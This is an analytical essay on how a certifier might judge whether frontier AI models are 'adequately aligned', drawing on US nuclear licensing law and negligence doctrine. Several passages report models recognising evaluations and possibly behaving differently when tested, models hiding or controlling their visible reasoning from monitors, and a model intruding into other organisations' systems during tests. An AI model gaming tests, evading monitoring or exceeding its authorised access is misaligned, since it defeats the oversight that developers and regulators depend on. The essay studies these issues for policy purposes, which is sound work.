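Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters that have hardly ever happened. They do this partly by breaking a reactor down into pumps, valves and generators, measuring how often each kind of component fails, and working out which combinations of failures would damage the core. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so there is a lot of data about the components. These estimates can be badly wrong, particularly about human error and shared causes of failure, but a pump can't detect that it is being tested and perform better as a result, as an AI model might.

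A frontier model might recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior. But suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of the 300 clean scenarios. Only 12 scenarios would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Twelve clean results show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate in that situation is below about 22%.

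Anthropic measured something narrower by examining activity inside the model. In 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, a reviewer connected the model's awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. If a certifier discarded 43% of 300 clean tests for this reason, the upper bound would rise only from 1% to 1.7%. The same clean record could therefore support an upper bound of 1%, 1.7% or 22%, depending on how the certifier interprets evaluation awareness.

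A serious gap is that a certifier doesn't know whether test results make the model look better or worse than it is, so it can't simply add a safety margin to them. A model that suspects a test will probably behave well, but it might instead decide that nothing it does is real. The four intrusions happened while Claude was under instructions that described its surroundings as a simulation, which may have made it more willing to attack.

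If tests before release are unreliable, a certifier could rely more on monitoring models in use, but that is also becoming harder. UK AISI found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked to, what their reasoning reveals. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

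Frontier models also have very little failure history, and it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are dated three weeks apart, and Mythos 5.2 followed seven weeks later. An engineer can use ten years of records on one type of valve to predict how the next valve of that type will behave, but a certifier who had used Mythos 5's sandbox record to predict Mythos 5.2's would have been wrong by a factor of about 13. That error was in the safe direction, but Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This matters most when a certifier is deciding whether to permit scaling, because there is no new model to test yet.

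### The case for setting a risk threshold anyway

A legislature could still state how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, argue that such thresholds are possible and useful. A risk threshold might prohibit releasing a model that would add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. They contrast this with a capability threshold, which identifies an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would make a model too dangerous without further precautions.

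They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, because these state directly what society cares about, and use them to work out where the capability thresholds should be. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because current estimates of risk are too unreliable. They also think regulators should ultimately define the risk thresholds, since regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what the public should accept.

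I think a numerical limit is useful even if evaluation awareness makes it hard to check whether a model is within it. Aviation regulators interpret the requirement that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers show that a new aircraft meets this limit with analysis, component tests and assumptions that the regulator can challenge, not by flying it for a billion hours. A legislature could set a similar limit for AI, for example that no release may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A certifier could still produce an optimistic estimate, but it could no longer admit that the risk was 1 in 100 and call that adequate.

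Developers have adopted the proposal's approach to capabilities more than its approach to risk. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the judgment but wants to know what higher figure would have changed it. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the company's evaluation of an earlier model, describes a February 2026 policy change that shifted emphasis from fixed thresholds to an overall assessment of risk. For alignment, the published result is a word such as "low".

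Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute. Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development that it could attribute to AI. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected strongly to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. The dispute is about whether 1.9 is close enough to 2, how much weight to give the top of the range, and what counts as "sustained". Still, these questions are much narrower than whether the acceleration is adequate, and an outsider who knows the figures can form a view on them.

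### Weak and strong discretion

Here, discretion means the range of outcomes a certifier may choose among without breaking the law. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he imagines a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced soldiers on patrol. The sergeant may find it hard to tell who they are, but the order sets a standard, and he can get the answer wrong. Dworkin calls this discretion in a weak sense. If the order is to take any five soldiers, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because the order sets no standard for choosing among them. People can still criticize his choice as stupid or spiteful, but not as disobedient. Dworkin describes another weak sense, in which an official has the last word, like a referee whose call nobody can overrule.

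Dworkin would probably deny that a certifier applying "adequately aligned" is in the same position as the sergeant who may take anybody. He argued that a judge applying words such as "reasonable" or "unjust" must turn to principles outside the text, and is still looking for the right answer when working out what they require. On this view, a certifier would have to consider the statute's purpose, its treatment of similar risks and basic fairness between developers, and could be wrong about what they implied. H. L. A. Hart, whose theory Dworkin was attacking, thought that legal language does not settle every case, and that where it doesn't, the official has to make law rather than find it.

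Dworkin's view is fairly convincing for some of the seven questions. A statute that describes mass-casualty attacks in its opening section gives a certifier a good reason to care more about those than about an unapproved email. His view is much less convincing about quantities. Suppose one certifier accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster in return for faster medical research, and another accepts only 1 in 10,000. It is hard to name a legal principle that would prove either of them mistaken, although either would be mistaken to accept 1 in 2.

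Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, avoids this dispute in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He says an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on the official's power leave a choice between acting in different ways or not acting at all. Because only effective limits count, a certifier has discretion in Davis's sense if there is one correct answer but nobody can discover that the certifier has departed from it, even if Dworkin is right about the law. Davis also stressed that doing nothing is a choice. A certifier who leaves a request unanswered for a year has therefore used power without issuing any decision that a court could easily review. Davis thought every legal system had needed discretion to fit decisions to individual cases, but he objected to the large amount he considered unnecessary.

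### Does vagueness make the certifier a policymaker?

The argument that an undefined adequacy test shifts power to the certifier has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To give a yes-or-no answer, somebody has to supply the content that the law left out.
2. The certifier supplies it.
3. Outsiders cannot tell a certifier's error from a legitimate judgment.
4. Therefore the certifier makes policy, by deciding how much risk the public has to bear.

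A certifier needs to supply content only where reasonable readings of the law diverge. It can reject a model that attacks its users in half of all tests without deciding whether the limit is 1% or 0.1%. It can also decide a harder case narrowly, by saying that the model is unacceptable wherever the line may be. But hard cases are likely to be common. Safety work takes money and time, so developers have a reason to stop once they expect to pass, which would leave many models close to where they think the line is. Sensible people could differ, for example, on a model with a 3.1% rate in a weakened sandbox.

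The certifier supplies the content of a vague standard only if nobody else has already done so. US federal law on employment discrimination did not define how large a disparity between groups was a problem or how an employer should prove that a hiring test was fair. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* recounts that federal guidelines issued in 1978 supplied thresholds and methods for the written aptitude tests of the time. Officials who applied them had far less to invent than the statute alone would suggest. Courts, professional bodies and earlier decisions can also fill the gap, but all of these sources take time to develop, and the early decisions under an AI statute would come before most of that material existed.

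Outsiders can catch some errors, such as a certifier misreading a log, ignoring a study, or approving one company's model at 3.1% and refusing another's at 2% on the same test. But they need the certifier to publish its reasons and evidence, and much of the evidence about frontier models is confidential.

Outsiders mostly could not judge a certifier by results. Imagine a strict certifier who approves only models with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and a lax one who accepts 1%. After ten approvals each, which might take a year, the strict one has a 99% chance of having had no disaster and the lax one has a 90% chance, so both will probably look fine. The rule of three applies to certifiers as it does to models, so it would take about 300 approvals without a disaster, or 30 years at ten a year, to show with 95% confidence that a certifier's decisions carried less than a 1% risk each. A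 single disaster would not prove that a certifier was lax, because even a strict one would sometimes be unlucky.

So the premises hold for close cases in the early years of a law, if nobody publishes detailed guidance and the evidence stays secret. Those are probably the normal conditions for certifying frontier models. It follows that the certifier makes policy in those cases, but this conclusion is weaker than critics of vague laws sometimes make it sound. The certifier might make policy well, and a legislature might deliberately give the choice to people who know more than it does. The argument doesn't show that certifiers will choose badly, whether by approving automatically or refusing arbitrarily.

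Precise wording would still leave someone with this power. Under wording A, the people who wrote the 1,000 scenarios and set the limit of one incident decided how much risk to allow. But they decided before any developer had applied, whereas a certifier applying vague wording knows which company will gain or lose.

### Formal and real authority

A certifier may have the right to decide and still not control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects are any good. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who is informed picks a project personally. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss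 accepts the subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly could be disastrous and their interests overlap to some extent. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose a certifier understands 20% of the requests it receives, and developers understand their own models 90% of the time. The certifier would really decide 20% of requests and the developers 72%, although every approval would carry the certifier's signature. In the remaining 8%, neither would know enough to propose anything.

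The developer would then supply the missing content in most cases, contrary to the premise that the certifier does. Just Security describes this happening under the European Union's AI Act. The bodies responsible for writing technical standards missed their August 2025 deadline, so companies worked out for themselves what the law's general requirements meant. Their documentation tends to become the working definition of compliance, and courts and regulators may later judge the same companies by it. A court might still reject a company's interpretation, but it would have no published alternative to use instead.

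Frontier developers have similar advantages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, according to the model's system card. When METR (2026) evaluated the research abilities of Mythos 5.2 before release, it had access to the model through Anthropic's API and some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. None of this was improper, and METR disclosed all of it. But a certifier who relied on such a summary would start from questions and evidence that the developer had helped to choose. Under wording A, this advantage extends only to the facts, while wording B also lets the developer propose the baseline, the relevant harms and the meaning of "adequate".

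Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't fit certification perfectly, though, because an uninformed certifier can safely refuse, an option the boss in their model lacks. Suppose that approving a good AI model brings 1 unit of benefit, approving a bad one does 20 units of harm, and refusing does neither. To get the best expected result, an uninformed certifier should accept the developer's word only if it believes the developer is right more than about 95% of the time (20/21). A certifier that trusts the developer at 98% will defer, giving the developer real authority, but one that trusts it at 90% will refuse, and the developer's private knowledge gives it no influence until the developer shares it.

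The burden of proof therefore matters beyond close statistical cases, because it also determines what happens when the certifier lacks information. If the developer has to prove that its model is adequately aligned, missing information leads to refusal, so the developer has a strong reason to open its records. If the certifier has to prove that the model is not adequately aligned, missing information leads to approval, so the developer gains by keeping its records closed. Two statutes could both use the phrase "adequately aligned" and still give the real authority to different parties, depending on who bears the burden.

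Developers do not know everything about their own models either. Anthropic missed the fourth intrusion when it first searched its records. It found the intrusion in August only because it was assembling material to share with METR, an outside evaluator that had not yet assessed anything.

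## "Adequate protection" in US nuclear law

American regulators have licensed nuclear reactors under an undefined adequacy test since the 1950s, so there is a long record of how officials and judges use such a test. Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a finding that a plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before it can receive an operating license. The Act does not define "adequate". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the finding until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The agency's own regulations also require "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public.

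"Adequate protection" leaves open how much risk the public should bear, and "reasonable assurance" leaves open how sure the agency must be that the risk is no higher than that. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in a Columbia law journal, treats the two phrases as interchangeable, citing a court decision. But two officials could agree that one serious accident per reactor in a million years is tolerable and still disagree about licensing a plant that they are only 80% sure meets that level. Whether the developer's 300 clean test results in the previous section passed also depended on both the risk allowed and the confidence required.

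The NRC has declined to put a number on "adequate protection" or "reasonable assurance." In 2009 opponents of a renewed license for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey wanted the agency to require 95% confidence that a corroded steel shell around the reactor was still thick enough. The commissioners answered that reasonable assurance depends on technical judgment and compliance with the regulations, not on 95% confidence or any other percentage.

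### A permit for an unproven design

The AEC started with very few rules. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that it judged applications one at a time because the technology was too new for universal standards and because it wanted companies to try different designs. Its staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, both reviewed each application. In 1956 the panel's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The AEC also had a legal duty to promote nuclear power. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, warned that unnecessary regulation might kill the industry before it got started.

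The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) began in January 1956, when a company applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The reactor was a fast breeder, then a relatively new type, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was at best noncommittal about its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued a provisional construction permit anyway, and later found "reasonable assurance" that a plant "of the general type proposed" could operate there without undue risk. Three labor unions went to court, arguing that the AEC had to make its full safety finding before it allowed construction.

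The Supreme Court ruled that the full finding could wait until the company applied for an operating license. The AEC had acknowledged that it wanted less assurance for construction than for operation. The Court therefore accepted that the same two words could stand for two levels of confidence in a single project.

The unions also feared that no agency would refuse to license a finished plant on which a company had spent heavily. The Court replied that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC could not take the investment into account. Officials may find the investment hard to ignore, and in 1979 a federal appeals court conceded that the same worry might have "practical force in some instances", but it refused to presume that officials would neglect their duty.

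The company finished its reactor, Fermi 1, and in October 1966 part of the fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt, and very little radiation escaped. Even this accident did not settle whether the AEC's judgment had been adequate, because people who thought the agency had been reckless could point to the melted fuel, while its defenders could point to the containment that had worked.

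### Which dangers count

The AEC's next important decision was which dangers it had to consider. Florida Power & Light wanted to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, argued that the AEC should consider the chance of a bombing attack from Cuba. The AEC would not let him question witnesses about it.

In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal. The judges called the Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency without telling it how to proceed. They agreed that Congress had been thinking of industrial accidents when it wrote about public health and safety. The AEC also had sensible reasons for its position. A power company cannot design a reactor to withstand every weapon in a modern arsenal, defending the country is the military's job, and much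 of the relevant information is secret.

The decision left out a danger that the Act's words could easily cover. Radiation would harm a Miami resident just as much if a bomb released it as if a broken pipe did. The AEC had decided which harms "adequate protection" covered, and the court's role was to check that this choice was permissible.

### The presumption from compliance

By the 1970s the agency's many safety rules, rather than the statute, determined most of what a plant had to do. The D.C. Circuit considered the rules' legal effect in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), which concerned the Maine Yankee plant. The plant's opponents had agreed that it met every regulation and that someone who spent a whole year at its boundary would receive about as much radiation as on one round-trip flight between New York and Los Angeles. But they argued that the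 agency still had to identify the remaining risks and explain why these were acceptable.

The court held that the agency could find protection adequate mainly because the plant complied with the rules, unless someone showed special circumstances that made the rules inadequate for that plant. The court saw no point in repeating the work behind the rules for every application. It also relied on a separate environmental review, in which the agency had weighed the plant's remaining risks against the need for its electricity. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but did not want the court to endorse treating compliance alone as enough whenever opponents lacked evidence of a special risk.

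The presumption brings an open standard much closer to a set of bright-line rules. For example, one of the agency's general design criteria calls for "abundant" emergency cooling of the reactor core, a word hardly clearer than "adequate". People who wanted the agency to shut reactors down relied on that word in the D.C. Circuit's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). But a more detailed rule requires calculations for a major pipe break to show that the metal tubes holding the fuel stay within 2,200°F and that no more than 17% of their thickness oxidizes. An engineer reviewing a cooling system can check those figures without judging what the public ought to tolerate.

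The 1980 Columbia note argues that in practice nobody could rebut the presumption. Opponents who raised a safety problem had to show that it affected their plant in some special way. If the problem was common to many plants, the agency could deal with it in separate proceedings while it went on issuing licenses. Local residents were also bound by rules that the agency had often made before they knew a plant was coming. (The presumption is also only as good as the agency's knowledge of whether a plant complies, which was poor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before 2002.)

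The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require more of a plant that already complies with its requirements. In a summary of the law reproduced in an American Nuclear Society article, William Ostendorff, then an NRC commissioner, describes the agency's authority over adequate protection as "extremely broad". He says that it has significant discretion to decide whether a plant meets the test and may decide case by case. The agency can also demand improvements that go beyond adequate protection, but cost then becomes a consideration.

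### How the label decides whether cost matters

A backfit is a new safety requirement for a plant that already has a license. Under a 1970 rule, the agency could order one if it would provide "substantial, additional protection" required for public health and safety. GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, later found that NRC staff disagreed about what counted as a backfit. It also found that individual offices had raised safety concerns without detailed analysis of the costs and benefits, and that utilities believed they had to satisfy these concerns to get approval.

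In 1985 the NRC began requiring that a backfit's benefits justify its costs. It exempted changes needed to keep risk within the existing standard of adequate protection, but planned to consider cost whenever it revised that standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the agency could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit divided safety requirements into two tiers. The NRC must ensure adequate protection, and it may not consider cost when deciding what that protection requires or when enforcing those requirements. Under another section of the Act, the NRC may require additional safety measures, and for those it can weigh costs as strictly as it likes.

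The court endorsed the agency's reasoning from a 1973 agency decision that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". It accepted that adequate protection is "not a self-defining concept" and that the NRC had to decide which safety measures the standard required. The judges therefore restricted the reasons the agency could use but left it to choose the level of safety. They also struck down the 1985 rule as a model of vagueness, and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose.

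The restriction is hard to apply. The court agreed that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and another pump or wall would nearly always make a plant slightly safer. The NRC has to stop requiring additions at some point, but it cannot cite cost as the reason. An official who thinks a measure costs too much could call it an improvement beyond adequate protection and then openly reject it because of its cost.

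When the NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, it stated clearly in the new text that cost would play no part in defining or redefining adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rule also needed "objective criteria" to separate measures necessary for adequate protection from those that went beyond it, because otherwise the agency could still consider cost without acknowledging it.

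In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit rejected the demand and upheld the rule. Congress had given no specific guidance, so the court considered it reasonable for the NRC to use its technical expertise to decide what was adequate case by case. According to a summary by ELR, a legal reporter, the NRC had fixed the 1985 rule's weaknesses by clarifying its ambiguities. The agency had to make clear whether it considered cost, but it did not have to say how much protection was adequate. The court left open challenges to how the agency applied the rule to a particular plant.

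The 1988 rule, section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations, still has this basic structure. Suppose that a new backup pump would cost $25 million at a plant with 20 years left to run. The staff estimate that it would cut the annual chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Ignoring any discount for future years, its expected benefit is

(1 / 100,000) × 20 × $50 billion = $10 million

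The NRC must order the pump, even at $250 million, if the commissioners decide that adequate protection requires it. If they decide it is an improvement beyond adequate protection, it will probably fail the cost test. Their decision largely determines whether the plant gets the pump, even though the pump and the estimates are the same either way. After 1989, the agency could make that decision without defining adequate protection.

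### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC already had numbers that looked like a definition. In 1986 it adopted a policy statement with two quantitative goals for people who live near a plant:

- Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

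About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore come to an annual risk of roughly 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

The commissioners treated these figures as aims, not as requirements or as the definition of adequate protection. A plant would not automatically lose its license for missing a goal, and it still had to obey every rule even if it met both. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals as guidance on how far to go with safety improvements. The goals are therefore meant to be stricter than the legal minimum, so adequate protection can permit more than 0.1% of background risk, but the NRC has never said how much more.

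One good reason for this caution was that estimates of accident risk were very uncertain. If the best estimate for a plant is 0.05% of background risk but the true figure could plausibly be ten times higher or lower, the plant might be well under a 0.1% limit or five times over it. A numerical limit for adequate protection would therefore have left "reasonable assurance" undefined, because the agency would still have had to decide how confident to be that a plant met the limit.

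The goals have still been useful. They gave engineers something to aim at, and the staff derived more practical targets from them, such as no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds for frontier AI in much the same way. An outsider can also compare a regulator's decision with a published goal, even if no court will enforce the goal.

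### What changed after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In July an NRC task force reported that American plants posed no imminent danger, but it described the safety requirements as a patchwork. Its first recommendation was a coherent framework for deciding what adequate protection requires. The commissioners closed that recommendation in 2014 without adopting such a framework.

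They had meanwhile imposed new requirements on several different legal grounds.

| Requirement | Ground | Did benefits have to justify costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Portable pumps and generators, and plans for using them (2012) | Adequate protection | No |
| Reliable vents for certain older reactor designs (2012) | Adequate protection | No |
| Gauges for the water level in spent fuel pools (2012) | Special exemption from the backfit rule | No |
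| Vents that still work after a core has melted (2013) | Substantial improvement beyond adequate protection | Yes |

The NRC issued all three 2012 orders on 12 March. A plant without the portable equipment could therefore provide adequate protection on 11 March and fall short a day later, although nobody had changed the plant or the statute. The commissioners had changed their minds because of what they learned from Fukushima, as an open standard allows. Although the agency considered the equipment necessary for adequate protection, it gave plants until the end of 2016 at the latest to put it in place and let them keep running in the meantime.

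The commissioners considered the gauges a significant improvement, but they did not rely on adequate protection to require them and did not want to apply the cost test either, so they exempted the order from the backfit rule. For the 2013 vents, the staff conceded that the benefits it could quantify did not cover the costs. It recommended the vents anyway, citing benefits it could not quantify, such as an extra layer of defense. Cost-benefit analysis limited the agency's discretion less than one would expect from the formula in the pump example.

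The commissioners' disagreements became more obvious in January 2019, when they approved a permanent rule based on the 2012 orders. After Fukushima, the NRC had made plants recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods, and some of the new hazards were worse than the plants had been designed for. The staff's draft would have required plants to protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. The commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement and leave the matter to plant-by-plant reviews.

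Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for hazards estimated in outdated, decades-old calculations. The majority considered the individual reviews sufficient. All five commissioners applied the same statute and had the same staff work, and a single different appointment could have reversed the result.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

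Congress and the president have pushed the NRC toward faster licensing without changing the words "adequate protection". The ADVANCE Act of 2024 made the NRC rewrite its mission statement to provide for efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance, according to the agency. The order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

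An executive order cannot override a statute, so under the 1987 decision the NRC still may not consider economic costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it may consider them for everything else. The deadline could still affect the level of safety, but less visibly. If reviewers have 18 months rather than 36 to become reasonably sure about an unfamiliar design, they may have to accept less evidence unless they are willing to refuse the license.

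*NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the NRC proposed conditional expiry dates for several regulations, including its aircraft assessment rule, in response to a separate executive order on deregulation. The aircraft rule requires designers of new reactors to study what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The NRC classed the rule as an improvement beyond adequate protection when it adopted it in 2009, so it can let the rule lapse without having to explain why it has changed its mind about what adequate protection requires.

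In October 2026 the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under Order 14300. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) reports that applicants for commercial licenses may now rely on analyses and tests from demonstration reactors run under the Energy Department or the War Department. Under the order, the NRC should concentrate on new risks and not revisit those that these departments have already addressed, but the final rule still requires applicants to show that they meet the NRC's requirements and to identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

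The following month the NRC announced that it would also narrow the work of the ACRS, the panel that had been noncommittal about the Detroit reactor. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the panel will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The panel's chairman supports the change. But "truly novel" is another open standard, because someone has to judge which technologies meet it, and it will help determine when the agency gets independent advice.

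Most of the rewrite is unfinished. The NRC proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August 2026. In *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the head of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear group, says the agency has nearly finished proposing the rules the order called for. The two most important here concern radiation protection and reactor licensing. A July timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives planned dates of 31 December 2026 for the final radiation rule and 29 December for the final licensing rule, both about five weeks after the order's deadline.

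The radiation proposal would remove an open-ended standard. Plants must now keep exposures within fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the NRC would drop ALARA but keep the limits, and would require stricter precautions as doses approached them. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said, "We're just removing the ambiguity."

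Removing this ambiguity could also weaken the requirement. The proposal keeps the annual limit, which is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for most workers, but deletes the duty to reduce doses further. If a plant could cheaply cut a worker's annual dose from 1 rem to half a rem, ALARA would require it to do so, but the 5-rem limit would not. The new precautions might fill part of this gap, and the NRC expects industry practice to help.

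By contrast, the licensing proposal gives the agency and applicants more room for judgment. Power Magazine counts 17 measures in it, including risk-based alternatives to prescriptive requirements. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists greater regulatory flexibility among the NRC's aims. Nieh said in an NRC statement that the proposal would strip out "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". In the same month, the agency proposed to replace an open standard because it was ambiguous and to loosen some bright-line rules because they were rigid. Both changes may be sensible, but they share a lighter burden on the industry rather than a preference for clear law.

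### What carries over to AI

A court reviewing an AI certifier would probably treat "adequately aligned" much as the D.C. Circuit treated "adequate protection". It might stop the certifier from considering something the legislature had excluded, but it would be unlikely to set an acceptable rate of unauthorized actions. However, the older nuclear cases come from a period when courts generally deferred more to agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves, but it also recognized that Congress can leave choices to an agency with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and "adequate" is a similar word.

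A certifier could also copy the AEC's decision about enemy attack. It might say that protecting a model from foreign intelligence services is the government's job, and leave theft out of its assessment. That would exclude a large risk, because a thief could retrain a stolen model to ignore its developer's intentions. Evidence that the model was aligned before the theft would then be of little use.

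The AEC could accept weaker assurance at the construction permit stage because a half-built reactor contains no fuel and so could not expose anybody to radiation. Scaling resembles that stage in that the model does not exist yet, but a new AI model can do harm before its developer asks to release it if staff give it access to tools or an internet connection. Claude's four intrusions into other organizations' systems happened during tests. A legislature that wanted a lower standard for scaling than for release would therefore need controls on how developers used the model before release.

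Backfitting an AI model can be easier than backfitting a nuclear plant, or impossible, depending on how the model is released. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it in hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while a utility may need months to install new equipment. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), neither the developer nor the certifier can recall every copy. A certifier that expects to discover problems later should want stronger evidence before approving that kind of release.

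Nuclear and AI regulation differ most in the rules behind the phrase "adequate protection." Engineers could heat samples of fuel tubing until they became brittle, and the results applied to every reactor that used the same metal. Even so, the AEC started with an interim limit of 2,300°F on the tubing's temperature and lowered it to 2,200°F only after hearings that lasted more than a year. Alignment test results carry over much less reliably from one model to the next.

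An AI certifier today is in roughly the position of the AEC in 1956, when it had no universal standards and relied on competent judgment. A legislature could quickly adopt the word "adequate", but a certifier could not presume adequacy from compliance until someone wrote the rules. The AEC adopted its general design criteria in 1971 and the 2,200°F limit around the end of 1973, nearly two decades after Congress passed the Act. Reactors changed slowly enough for the rules to catch up, but frontier AI developers replace their models within months.

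## "Reasonable care" in AI bills

The legislators behind the best-known state bills on AI took their main phrase, "reasonable care," from accident law rather than nuclear law. Reasonable care is the care a prudent person would take in the circumstances. Someone who takes less and injures another person as a result is negligent and has to pay for the damage.

An adequacy test applies to a product, while reasonable care concerns its developer's conduct. Suppose one developer runs every safety test its profession knows of, fixes what it finds, and releases a model that later turns out to be badly aligned and sabotages its users' backups. Another developer runs no tests but happens to release a well aligned, harmless model. A certifier that judged only whether the developers took reasonable care would approve the first model and reject the second.

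Courts also usually judge care after the harm has happened. An injured person sues, both sides present evidence about a particular accident, and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant should have done more. The court doesn't have to decide how safe cars or barges should be in general.

### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, put the idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor, hit a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size of the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of "adequate precautions". An owner is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

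*B* < *P* × *L*

Strictly, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm, since few precautions remove a danger completely.

Suppose a developer could pay outside experts to attack its model for another month before release. The month costs $20 million and would prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is

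(1 / 1,000) × $100 billion = $100 million

and the developer is negligent if it skips the extra month. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the expected damage is

(1 / 1,000,000) × $100 billion = $100,000

and a prudent developer would release the model straight away, because the precaution costs 200 times what it saves. The answer changes at 1 in 5,000.

A court deciding a barge case can look at how often moorings fail in a busy harbor. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so one honest expert could put the chance above 1 in 5,000 and another below it, and alignment tests like those described earlier would not show which of them was right. The formula shows that they disagree about the probability, but it does not help resolve the disagreement.

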